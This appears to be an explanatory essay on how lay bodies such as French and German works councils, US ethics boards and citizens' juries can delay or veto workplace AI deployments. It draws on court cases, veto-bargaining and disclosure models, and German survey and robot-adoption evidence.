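# Giving non-expert bodies a veto over technical AI deployments

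## What a veto held by non-experts is

Many institutions ask people without specialist training to judge a technical system before it goes into use. Elected employees do this on works councils, members of the public on research ethics boards, and patients on some hospital committees. Citizens' juries, which usually recruit by lot, hear witnesses and report on a question, and local councillors vote on what a town may install. Each of these is a lay body, a group whose members are not chosen for technical expertise in the system under review. The deployer is the employer, hospital, authority or company that wants to use the system. Most lay bodies can only delay or object, though people often say they have a veto. The difference matters more now that some writers want to give the public a similar power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

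### An assistant switched off, then on again

By mid-2025 Infopro Digital, a French publisher of trade magazines, had given staff AI tools that could polish prose, transcribe recordings and draft articles from the transcripts. At two of its subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, employees elect works councils to represent them, and they do not choose the members for their knowledge of software. French companies with at least 50 employees must consult the council before they introduce a new technology. *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a note by the law firm Flichy Grangé, adds that they may not implement the project during the consultation. Infopro had not consulted the councils. According to the councils' statement in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the journalists'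 union SNJ, management maintained that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work.

The councils went to court, and on 15 July 2025 a judge in Créteil ordered the company to disable the tools until the consultation was over, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of breach. The order was narrower than the councils had wanted. *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, records that the company's internal working groups on AI could continue.

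SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the councils' own account, describes what followed and is openly hostile to management. The company switched off ChatGPT and an assistant called Digi in late August but left other tools running. Consultation opened in late September. The councils appointed a consultancy, which spent two months on the project and judged the company's plan largely incomplete and the staff untrained. Both councils then gave negative opinions. Management promised a training plan, turned down a charter on AI use, and switched the two tools back on after roughly three months.

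So the councils used two different powers. The first was a delaying veto, which can hold up a deployment until a set procedure is finished but cannot stop it permanently. Once the procedure ended, they had only an advisory refusal, a negative opinion that the deployer may disregard (in some systems only if it gives reasons). A binding veto is a power to refuse that the deployer cannot lawfully ignore. Austrian works councils have one over control systems that affect human dignity. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) explains that using such a system without a works agreement is unlawful.

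### Five questions to ask of any such power

A label like "veto" or "consultation" leaves out most of what one needs to know about a body's power, including which deployments trigger it, what information the body receives, who advises the body, what happens by default, who can override a refusal, and whether the body can later withdraw its approval.

The legal trigger for involving a works council can decide whether it gets a say at all. In February 2026 a Paris court held that a company did not have to consult its council about Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant. The company was offering it to volunteers in a four-month trial, and the judge saw no specific effect on anyone's tasks or health. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, a trial that drags on could leave the council facing a decision already made, and the council could then fairly demand consultation. Until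 then, a deployer has a good chance of avoiding consultation by calling the project a pilot. German law uses a different trigger. The statute covers devices "designed to monitor" employees, but according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), the courts count any equipment suitable for monitoring, which includes a great deal of modern software.

A body usually gets its information from the deployer, who may not have much. In Microsoft's (2024) account of introducing Copilot to its own staff, a manager in France admits that the company did not have all the answers about the product's impact, although a consultation normally requires the details. Advisers can fill part of the gap. Infopro's councils had their consultancy, and the German Works Constitution Act (in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice) treats an expert as necessary whenever a council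 has to assess the introduction of AI. Without such help, a body may hold formal authority, the legal right to decide, while real authority stays with whoever has the information.

A default determines what happens when a body doesn't respond. In France, *Article R2312-6* of French Business Law treats a council's silence as a negative opinion after one month, or two if an expert is involved. The consultation is then complete and the employer can go ahead, just as it could if the council had actually given a negative opinion. An override is a procedure by which another body can set a refusal aside. In Germany, where certain measures need the council's agreement (co-determination), a deadlock goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who breaks ties.

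The right to end an agreement may not let a council stop a system it has already approved. In Germany, either side can normally terminate a works agreement with three months' notice. But in any matter that the conciliation board could decide, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them, so terminating the agreement does not by itself switch the system off.

The table compares the main kinds of lay body on these questions. Hospital committees, citizens' juries and local authorities vary widely, so their rows give only the usual pattern.

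| Body | Trigger | Information | Advice | Default and override | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French works council | New technology likely to affect working conditions | Employer's account of the project | Expert whom the council appoints | Silence counts as a negative opinion; employer may then proceed | No approval to withdraw; later stages can need fresh consultation |
| German works council | Equipment suitable for monitoring staff, among other measures | Employer's documents | Expert, presumed necessary for AI | No introduction without agreement; conciliation board can override | Notice possible, but old terms usually continue |
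| US research ethics board | Research on human participants within federal rules | Researchers' protocol | Mostly its own expert members | No study without approval; the institution cannot override | Board can suspend or end approval |
| Hospital committee | Hospital's own policy | Hospital and supplier | Clinicians and technical staff | Management usually decides | Depends on the hospital |
| Citizens' jury | A commission from an authority or organisation | Briefings and witnesses | Witnesses, often picked by organisers | Commissioning body decides | None; the jury disbands |
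| Local authority | Depends on the law that gives it the power | Applicant or public agency | Its own officials | Refusal can bind; courts or higher government may override | Depends on the permit or ordinance |

Very few of these bodies can stop a system on their own authority. The American research ethics board, or institutional review board (IRB), has the strongest power to refuse. University officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by the board, according to Brown University's *Sec. 46.112 Review by Institution*. eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* applies the same rule to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. But the board is only partly a lay body. Federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are non-scientific, according to the US health department's *Recommendation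 on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, and the other members can outvote that person. A citizens' jury consists entirely of lay people but normally has no power to bind anyone, although some proposals would make the decisions of citizens' assemblies on AI binding.

### Why give non-experts this power

One argument for the veto is that people who will have to live or work under a system should be able to consent to it or refuse it. Since a firm can hardly run different software for each employee, a representative body decides on their behalf. This is a weaker form of consent, because an employee who opposes the tool must still work under it if the body approves it.

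Another argument is that technical expertise does not settle questions of value. An engineer can estimate how often a transcription tool garbles a name, but has no special standing to decide whether that error rate is tolerable in a signed article or who should carry the blame. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that groups of 12 and 28 participants who judged Montréal street scenes agreed more on some visible qualities than on social ones such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought people closer on some criteria but left real differences on others. The samples are tiny and the subject is streets, not risk, but the result is consistent with the idea that some disagreement does not come from ignorance an expert could correct.

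A non-expert body also has distance from the project. People who have spent a year on a deployment have reasons to want it finished, and may describe it more favourably as a result. Infopro's management had told the councils that generative AI would not affect employment. According to the councils' statement in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026), management cited technological change in May 2026 when it announced plans to abolish all 19 permanent sub-editor posts and create five whose holders would have to work with AI. Management may have believed its earlier assurance, but the councils still had good reason to want a second source.

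The arguments from consent and from distance support giving the veto to different people. The argument from consent favors a body such as a works council, whose members have the most at stake and so are not impartial. A randomly selected jury better suits the argument from distance, which requires people with nothing to gain or lose. It is hard to see how any single body could fully satisfy both arguments.

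### What critics say

The obvious objection to a non-expert veto is that people who do not understand a system may block a good one or approve a bad one. The available evidence from works councils points mostly to underusing the veto. Austrian councils had a binding veto over monitoring technology, but an older Eurofound report, *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, found that they made limited use of their rights, "often owing to lack of expertise".

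Employers' lawyers complain most often about delay. German councils can take an AI tool to conciliation or ask a labour court for an injunction, and Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns that conciliation often holds projects up substantially. A three-month delay might matter more for a tool that detects tumours than for an office assistant. Delay is not inevitable, though. Microsoft's German council at first resisted Copilot, then agreed to what the company calls conditional tolerance, under which staff could use the product with restrictions while the council reviewed it. Microsoft says this made deployment faster. The arrangement is sensible, although Microsoft's claim should be treated with some caution because the company was promoting its own product.

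Critics also worry about capture, where an organised interest takes over the veto and uses it for its own ends. The law firm Luther complains that some German councils obstruct software for the sake of exercising their rights, with little thought for employees or the company. Infopro's council members belonged to five different unions, and unions have aims beyond judging a transcription tool on its merits. The deployer can also capture the veto, because a body that depends on it for information, budget or its members' careers may come to approve whatever the deployer proposes.

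### The case that review without refusal is empty

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on military uses of AI research, rejects the compromise these objections might suggest, in which lay people comment and the deployer decides. It argues that ethics statements and impact assessments have produced plenty of knowledge about harm but almost no ability to prevent it. Responsibility is spread over researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices, so nobody has both the authority and the duty to say no. An institution that holds back on its own loses money to competitors that do not. The paperwork can also become a substitute for a decision, which the paper calls laundering. The paper proposes an "institutional veto" over the transfer and deployment of research, with triggers defined in advance, appeals, and protection for those who refuse.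 Affected communities would hold real power in it, so that their objections could block a project.

The diagnosis of laundering is persuasive, and Infopro's councils would recognise it. The design of the veto is less settled. Sahoo and colleagues say the veto should not cover publication, yet their sample grant condition requires a committee to review work before it is published. That committee would have at least two academics, one ethics or policy expert and two community representatives, so at its minimum size experts would outnumber lay members three to two.

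The paper's precedents are nuclear inspections, export controls and institutional review boards (IRBs). Inspectors and licensing officials are specialists, so only the IRB is a precedent for giving lay people any part in a refusal. According to the paper, IRBs have reduced abuse of research participants, but boards short of money and expertise may miss harms, and no IRB controls how others use the findings once they are public.

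The paper also has a quantitative model, which readers could easily mistake for evidence. It calculates the share of harm prevented by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how thoroughly an institution documents risks, how enforceable responsibility is, and how much restraint institutions show. Without a veto, enforceability is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each one coordinates. The default values of six actors and 0.95 give about 0.13. Restraint is calculated from funding, prestige and cost, and its equilibrium is 0.15 with the default coefficients. In the model, review therefore prevents about 2% of the harm even with perfect documentation.

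The paper models a veto by setting enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces, so an enforcement level of 0.8 prevents 80% of the harm in the model. None of this is based on data, and the paper itself calls the parameters "magic numbers". The finding that review alone achieves little follows from the values chosen for them.

In the model, the veto's effect depends heavily on the enforcement level. At 0.01, which represents a committee that almost never refuses because it cannot understand the file or is afraid to offend its host, the veto prevents less harm than voluntary review did. Whether a real lay body would be closer to 0.8 or 0.01 depends on its information, advisers and independence, none of which the model includes.

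## How the power to refuse becomes influence

A veto can change a deployment even if nobody uses it. An employer who expects the works council to reject a plan can moderate it before submitting it, so a council that has never refused anything might be powerful or powerless. Economists and political scientists have modelled the power to refuse both as a bargaining position and as a decision made without full information. Their models are simple, but one can check their predictions against real bodies.

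### Bargaining against the default

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of bargaining under a veto. It is based on American towns where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback set by law takes effect, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. Only the official, called the agenda setter, can make a proposal, so voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best.

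The same reasoning applies to a works council. Suppose AI monitoring can range from 0 (none) to 10 (everything the software can record). The employer wants 10. The council wants 4, perhaps because some records protect staff from unfair blame, and it dislikes a point too much as strongly as a point too little. If a refusal means no monitoring, it leaves the council 4 points from its ideal. A level of 8 is also 4 points away, so the council will accept anything up to 8, and the employer proposes 8.

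If the default is instead 3, because an earlier agreement already allows that much, a refusal leaves the council only 1 point from its ideal of 4. The council will accept nothing above 5, so the employer proposes 5. In general, if the council's ideal is v and the default d is below it, the highest level it accepts is 2v − d.

The council does better when the employer can already do some monitoring without asking. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may likewise be better off if an official can levy some tax without a vote, because a fallback of zero lets the official threaten them with having no service. With a default of 0, the veto still helps the council, since the employer would otherwise set monitoring at 10, but the council ends up no better off than if it had refused.

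An advisory refusal amounts to a default of 10, so it achieves nothing in the model. But Infopro's councils obtained the promise of a training plan, so the delay or the publicity probably gave them some leverage that the model leaves out.

Romer and Rosenthal also imagine a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the replacement voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would not make the new bridge's size depend on the old one's condition. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer cannot alter the fallback, but a deployer sometimes can. An employer who neglects the old scheduling software until staff can barely use it makes refusal more painful, and can then ask for more in the replacement.

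Where an arbitrator settles deadlocks, as the conciliation board does in Germany, the award both sides expect acts as the default. Suppose the council wants 4, the employer wants 10, and both expect the board to split the difference. The council then accepts anything up to 7, so the employer proposes 7. With an absolute veto and a default of 0, the council would get 8, which is further from what it wants. Letting an arbitrator override a veto therefore does not always weaken the body that holds it.

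A dispute also takes up both sides' time and money. Farber and Katz, in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, explain that the threat of a strike creates a "contract zone", a range of possible settlements, because a strike would hurt both sides. Conciliation can also create one. If going through it is as bad for each side as losing one point, the council will accept up to 8 to avoid it and the employer will come down to 6.

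Where they settle between 6 and 8 depends on who can make the final offer. The model's main limit is its assumption that the employer makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal and knows exactly what the council will accept. Real councils make counter-offers. They can also turn down a tolerable offer in the hope of a better one, which is the central problem in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022). An employer who does not know what the council wants may do best to offer several options, and *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that the veto holder then often gets its first choice. Repeated votes can also help the proposer, and *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considers how an official might exploit them. The 8 and the 5 are therefore better read as the most an employer could get than as forecasts.

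The model predicts that deployers should get more where a refusal would leave the body worse off. Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test this on Oregon school districts, whose legal fallback depended on a budget figure from 1916. Districts with a low figure should have ended up spending more. A similar test for AI would compare agreements on the same software in workplaces with different defaults, and compare the employer's first draft with the final terms.

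### Deciding without understanding

The analysis so far assumes that the council knows what it is accepting, but often it cannot tell whether a system will do harm. Suppose that, to the people affected, a good deployment is worth 2, a harmful one is worth −10, and refusing is worth 0. If the chance of harm is p, approval is worth on average 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. This is positive only if p is below 1/6, or about 17%, so an uninformed council should refuse whenever p is higher than that.

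A body that cannot tell harmful proposals from good ones has to give them all the same answer. If 10% of proposals are harmful, approval is worth 0.8 on average, so the body approves everything, including the harmful tenth. If 20% are harmful, approval is worth −0.4 on average, so the body refuses everything and loses the good 80%. Both policies are rational given what the body knows, though an observer might call the first a rubber stamp and the second obstruction.

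Advice lets a body treat some proposals differently from others. Suppose 20% of proposals are harmful and an adviser judges both good and harmful systems correctly 80% of the time. For 100 proposals, the adviser's opinions would be as follows.

| | Adviser says "safe" | Adviser says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good systems | 64 | 16 |
| 20 harmful systems | 4 | 16 |

Of the 68 systems with a "safe" opinion, 4 are harmful. This is about 6%, well below the threshold, so the body approves all 68. Half of the other 32 are harmful, so the body refuses all 32. The 64 good systems it approves add 128 and the 4 harmful ones subtract 40, which leaves 88, or 0.88 per proposal, compared with 0 when the body refused everything. A perfect adviser would raise the value to 1.6 per proposal.

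An adviser who always says "safe" gives the body no useful information, because the chance of harm is still 20% after hearing the opinion and the body still refuses. Yet this adviser is right 80% of the time, since 80% of the systems are good. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that advice is useful. The body needs to know how often the adviser has called a harmful system harmful.

Honest advice can be worthless if it isn't accurate enough. When 20% of proposals are harmful, an adviser has to be right more than about 56% of the time for a "safe" opinion to bring the risk below 1/6, the threshold for approval. Good advice is also worth less when the body would have approved anyway. If only 10% of proposals are harmful, an adviser who is right 80% of the time raises the expected value from 0.8 to 1.24, a gain of 0.44, compared with 0.88 when 20% are harmful.

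If this account is right, we should expect uninformed bodies to approve nearly everything or nearly nothing, and to change their minds more readily after a general AI scandal than after reading the file on a particular proposal. We should expect informed bodies to distinguish between proposals. The approval rate alone cannot show whether a body is informed, and nobody can observe the harm that a refused system would have done. Researchers can address this by testing a body with proposals whose defects the researchers already know.

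### When the deployer picks the proposal and the evidence

The calculation takes the 20% as given, but a deployer chooses which system to propose and often which tests to run. Suppose it designs a test that all 80 good systems pass, along with 15 of the 20 harmful ones. Only 16% of the systems that pass are harmful, so the body is right to approve all 95. The body then gains just 0.10 per proposal, compared with 0.88 from the independent adviser, even though the deployer hasn't lied.

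*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) analyses a proposer who also controls the evidence the veto holder sees. When the proposer expects its interests to differ enough from the veto holder's, it does best to reveal only part of the information, and a test with two possible outcomes is enough to do this. The proposer then has more power over the result than it would by controlling the proposal alone.

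A body may refuse good systems if it suspects that the proposer picked the option that best suits the proposer. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), a proposer privately sees several workable options and puts one forward. The paper's main example has eight options, each worth some amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the veto holder, where x is random with an average of 1. An option picked at random would benefit both sides about 86% of the time. The veto holder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal.

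If a veto holder who could not evaluate proposals always approved them, the proposer would too often choose options that harm it. If it always refused them, the proposer would have no reason to try anything harmful, and refusal would be a mistake. The only stable outcome is for the veto holder to approve about 17% of the proposals it cannot evaluate. The proposer then offers something good for both sides 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass. (The veto holder evaluates a quarter of them and accepts 84% of those; it accepts 17% of the rest.)

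The model gives a good reason why real committees might distrust a mostly honest deployer, although they do not decide by lottery. Both sides would do better if someone picked one of the eight options at random. Both also gain as the veto holder becomes more likely to understand the proposal, until it starts approving even proposals it cannot evaluate. After that, only the veto holder gains. So a deployer facing a suspicious council may have a selfish reason to pay for the council's training.

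Requiring the deployer to offer a choice of systems is less reliable. Offering two systems instead of one raises acceptance if the deployer had few to choose from. If it had eight, acceptance falls from about a third to about a quarter, because the uninformed veto holder suspects that both are bad.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how one person can have the formal right to decide while another effectively makes the decision. In the model, a manager and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is worthwhile. If the manager finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blindly.

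Suppose the manager has a 20% chance of learning what the projects are worth and the subordinate has a 90% chance. The manager makes her own choice in 20% of cases. The subordinate is informed in 90% of the rest, so his choice goes through in 72% of all cases. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The manager has formal authority throughout, but the subordinate has real authority most of the time. A lay body is usually in a weaker position than this manager, because even when fully informed it can only accept or reject what the deployer has proposed.

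In the model, it is sensible for the manager to rubber-stamp the subordinate's favourite project because it is good enough for her on average. Aghion and Tirole change that assumption in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the manager and the subordinate can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules it out. A lay body can do the same without understanding the system, provided it understands the proof or trusts someone who does. The threat works best when the body would refuse without evidence. In the earlier example, a body that believes 20% of proposals are harmful gives the deployer a strong reason to produce evidence, while one that believes 10% are will approve without it.

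Real authority moves to the subordinate when the manager oversees too many people or has to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose project does not suit the manager might even submit it late, to leave her less time to look into it. He may also withhold early information if he expects her to use it to overrule him. Giving lay bodies a veto may likewise make a deployer with something to lose less open, and this drawback is a good argument for a legal duty to hand over documents.

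The theory predicts that a body will change fewer proposals as its caseload grows and its deadlines shorten, and more when it has its own adviser. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that people do not submit proposals they expect to be rejected. They also suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and who is courted within the organisation. If a supplier spends its time on the IT department and only sends the works council a slide deck, the IT department probably has the real authority.

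### Relying on people with an interest in the answer

Most lay bodies get their facts from someone who wants a particular decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask when such information is enough for a good decision. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot invent one. A transcription tool's error rate on a set of recordings can be verifiable if the council can repeat the test. Infopro's assurance that AI would not affect employment was not verifiable, because it was a forecast.

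A sceptical council may be able to learn a tool's error rate from the supplier alone. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the supplier knows which. A council that hears nothing might assume the average, 9%. A supplier with a rate of 1% or 5% would then disclose it, while one with a rate of 10% or 20% would keep quiet. Once the council realises this, it should take silence to mean 10% or 20%, an average of 15%. A supplier with a rate of 10% would now prefer to disclose it, and only one with a rate of 20% would have any reason to stay silent, so the council can work out the rate in all four cases.

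This requires the council to know that an error rate exists and that the supplier has measured it, and to be more suspicious than many people are. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A works council that reviews two or three AI systems a year, and may never learn how they turned out, gets very little such feedback.

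A sceptical body also cannot learn what nobody has looked for. Escudé (2023) models a sender who investigates in secret and has limited scope to misreport the findings. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. But a deployer that never tested its tool on regional accents has no findings about them to report, so a body may need the power to order tests as well as see the results.

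Competition between informants can make up for a decision maker's limited expertise, but Milgrom and Roberts find that it is not generally sufficient if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps most when the informants' interests are sharply opposed, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. Otherwise the decision maker needs both competing informants and a good deal of scepticism.

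Lay bodies should therefore learn more from opposing witnesses than from several experts who all favour the deployment. Experiments on opposing experts can test this prediction. The witnesses also need access to the same facts. A union's consultant who has not been able to run the software cannot contradict the supplier's error rate.

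## Works councils: agreement before a system is introduced

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. The employer then needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees. Few lay bodies have as much power over such a wide range of ordinary technology, although a conciliation board can override a refusal.

### From a plan to a works agreement

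Suppose a company wants an AI assistant for its call centre. The assistant would transcribe each call, suggest answers to the agent and write a summary for the customer's file.

The company's first duty arises during planning. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires it to tell the council about planned working procedures, and since 2021 the section has mentioned AI by name. The company must hand over the necessary documents and discuss the effects on people's work early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The council would want to know what the assistant stores, who can search that data and whether supervisors will see results for individual agents. If the council does not get this information, it can go to court for it, as Covington notes, but section 90 does not allow it to block the assistant.

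The council's power to refuse comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which covers monitoring devices. The courts apply it to anything capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment matters, applied the rule to a company's Facebook page because visitors could post comments about particular employees' behaviour. In 2018 it applied the rule to an Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance, and refused to exempt software just because it is commonplace. The employer therefore needs the council's agreement to introduce the call-centre assistant, even if no supervisor intends to read a transcript.

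The council can have other rights over the same tool. It has a say over health and safety and over rules of conduct, which may include rules on using AI. If the company wanted software to help select people for redundancy, it would also need the council's agreement on the selection criteria. Covington expects that a general assistant such as Copilot would not normally trigger this requirement.

The two sides usually write their terms into a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to the employees it covers. For the call centre, it might permit summaries, forbid supervisors to rank agents by them and set a date for deleting transcripts. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, sets out the main parts of an AI agreement, and HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a publicly funded research centre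 in Bochum, offers a model agreement with commentary. Negotiations over software still typically take months, and the two sides usually argue about data protection, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection*, a note by a law firm that takes the employers' side.

### When the two sides cannot agree

If the company switches the assistant on without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction. The court can also suspend a system that is already running, and may hold that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. But an injunction's usefulness depends on its wording. Loschelder (2026) describes a case, not involving AI, in which the council of a municipal hospital group won an order under section 87 in 2019. The dispute over enforcing it reached the Federal Labour Court in 2025, and the court held that judges must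 interpret the order itself to determine what the employer may not do.

Some of these cases end in a settlement. Arbeitsgericht Hannover's *Beschluss 83 GRa 1/26* (2026) records one between a works council and an employer who wanted to introduce a software module on vehicle condition. The council gave its consent, and the employer could start using the module on 1 May 2026.

Either side can take a deadlock to the conciliation board. The board has a neutral chair, usually a labour judge. If the employer and council cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only in a second round, after the two sides' members have tied and discussed the matter further. The employer pays for the whole procedure.

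The board's award replaces the missing agreement. The council's veto is binding in that the company cannot lawfully use the assistant while the dispute lasts, but the board can override it. The board must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees, and in principle it could prohibit the assistant altogether. It is more likely to impose conditions, because limits on who may read the transcripts would meet many of the objections to them.

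This override passes the decision to someone who may know no more about AI than the council does. A labour judge is an expert in employment law and settling disputes, but has no special training in language models. The board's understanding of the tool depends on the evidence it hears, so a council that needed its own expert during negotiations will need one at this stage too.

In a case from Hesse, a conciliation board overrode a works council and set the terms on which an employer could introduce "HCM – People Engine", a personnel system for managing employees' master data. The terms covered the software's functions and the conditions under which the employer could use log data to check on performance and behaviour. The council challenged the board's decision in court, arguing that the terms did too little to protect personal data, particularly data processed in the United States. A labour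 court in Fulda upheld the decision, as did the regional labour court on 5 December 2024 (Simmons & Simmons, *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*, 2025).

### Where the veto stops

The regional court's reasoning affects other councils. A conciliation board can rule only on matters where the council has an enforceable right, and the court held that data protection is not one of them, because legislation already governs it and the employer must comply regardless of the council's view. The council may still supervise compliance and demand information, and the two sides may agree on more specific rules, but the council cannot hold up a system until it gets them. The boundary is awkward in practice. A council can insist on banning supervisors from reading the logs, because that limits monitoring, but it probably can't insist on where the supplier stores them. Simmons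 & Simmons caution that other regional courts may not follow the ruling.

A council may also have no veto when staff use their own accounts. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a group works council's request for an interim order to block ChatGPT. The company let employees use it for work through private accounts in a web browser and had published guidelines for doing so. ChatGPT recorded what employees typed, but the employer had no access to those records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which an employer may direct without the council's agreement.

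An employer would probably need the council's agreement to provide the same assistant through company accounts with logs that an administrator can open. This gives employers an incentive to avoid the council by choosing the arrangement that leaves them with less control over their own confidential data. But few large companies would want that for long, and one first-instance ruling does not bind other courts.

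A more serious gap is that the council can refuse the call-centre assistant because it stores transcripts, but not because the company expects to need fewer agents. If AI leads to a major change in operations, the employer must consult the council and negotiate over how to carry out the change. According to Covington's overview, the council cannot force an agreement on how this is done, but it can insist on a social plan that compensates employees for their losses. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) points out that councils can in practice use their strong powers in some fields to get employers to cooperate in fields where councils have none.

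Most German employees have no works council. Findeisen and colleagues cite figures showing that 41% worked in a plant with one in 2015, ranging from 9% in plants with five to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500. At a parliamentary hearing, a Social Democrat member put the overall figure at about 39%, down from about 48% in 2002, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 53. Sitzung* (2023). Without a council, nobody can exercise the veto. If employees elect one later, it can claim its rights over monitoring systems that are already running, according to Covington.

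Software also changes after a council has agreed to it. Section 87 covers the use of a system as well as its introduction, so an update that adds a new way of monitoring people needs fresh agreement. The supplier of the call-centre assistant might add a feature that ranks agents by how fast they resolve complaints. The council may struggle to find out, since the employer may not have noticed the feature either. The volume of software makes this harder. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a talk from the works council side at Siemens, Kuttner (2026) explains that every area of the company uses AI and that the company buys and develops software all over the world. A council could hardly negotiate each release separately. It can ask for an agreement that keeps new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them, but this still relies on the employer to spot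 them.

### How often councils get a say

For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 385 German companies with works councils by telephone in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They interviewed a manager at every company, and a council member at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The sample leaves out workplaces with fewer than 50 employees and over-represents large ones, where cooperation was somewhat more common, so it probably makes co-determination look better than it is.

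In 2025, 53% of council members reported that management always or regularly involved them in introducing new technology. Fewer had a regular say in planning, when companies make many of the important design decisions. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack put the share at 35%, but the chart in their German edition, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), gives 35% for 2024 and 40% for 2025. On either figure, most councils had no regular say at the stage where section 90 is supposed to help them.

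Krzywdzinski and Wotschack divide councils into a cooperative half and a conflict-ridden half that must fight repeatedly even for rights the law guarantees. Council members' answers suggest a less clear division. On the introduction of technology, 29% chose "sometimes" and only 18% "rarely or never". The question also covered all new technology, including machines that can't monitor anyone, so a council that management left out had not necessarily lost a legal right.

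Written agreements on AI are still uncommon, but they are spreading fast. Four companies had an agreement specifically about AI in 2024. In 2025, 31 did, or 13% of those where a council member answered. Among companies that took part in both years, the number rose from two to 12, so the increase does not simply reflect a different sample. The share of companies with general rules on IT systems that also apply to AI rose from 25% to 37%. At most about half of the companies had either kind of agreement in 2025, while 62% of the managers interviewed reported at least one AI application in regular use. Some of those applications may need no agreement because they hold no data about employees. Others may be running without an agreement that the law requires, although the survey cannot show how many.

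In the 2024 survey data, employees were also more accepting of AI where companies involved the council and the workforce, although managers and council members estimated acceptance on employees' behalf. Involving the council might reassure people or lead to a better tool. But managers who consult the council may also treat staff well in other ways, and it is easier to involve a council in a project that nobody minds.

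Between the two surveys, the share of managers who considered acceptance high rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of council members from 28% to 40%. Councils' involvement hardly changed over the same period, so it can't explain much of the increase. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that people had become used to chatbots at home, which seems a more plausible explanation.

### Do councils block technology?

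The Weizenbaum surveys provide little evidence on whether councils obstruct AI, as employers complain. Managers rated ten difficulties, including data protection (a problem for 60% in 2025) and recruiting qualified staff (50%), but the works council was not among them. Some companies had abandoned AI after a pilot, most often in IT, where 40 had done so. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to exaggerated expectations of the technology rather than opposition from staff.

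Better evidence exists for industrial robots. Findeisen and colleagues studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They used records on 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, who had all been with their employer for at least two years before the robots arrived. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker, in the same industry and type of occupation, in a plant that did not. Either both plants had a council or neither did. They then compared the effect of robots in plants with councils to the effect in plants without.

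Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at their plant if it had a council, but not if it had none. The effect is sizeable, given that about 12% of all the workers had left their original plant after three years. It appeared mainly where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, companies kept their staff with or without a council. Workers aged 55 and over benefited most, because people who lose a job at that age find it harder to get another. Councils also prevented pay cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose wages were about 3.5% higher than they would otherwise have been.

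Findeisen and colleagues found no systematic difference between plants with and without works councils in how likely they were to use robots or start using them. Among plants that adopted robots, those with councils installed no fewer per worker, but their share of large robots that work behind a safety fence, a type associated with high productivity, was 17 percentage points higher. Adopters with councils also trained more of their workers and had higher value added per worker, a measure of productivity, as the table shows.

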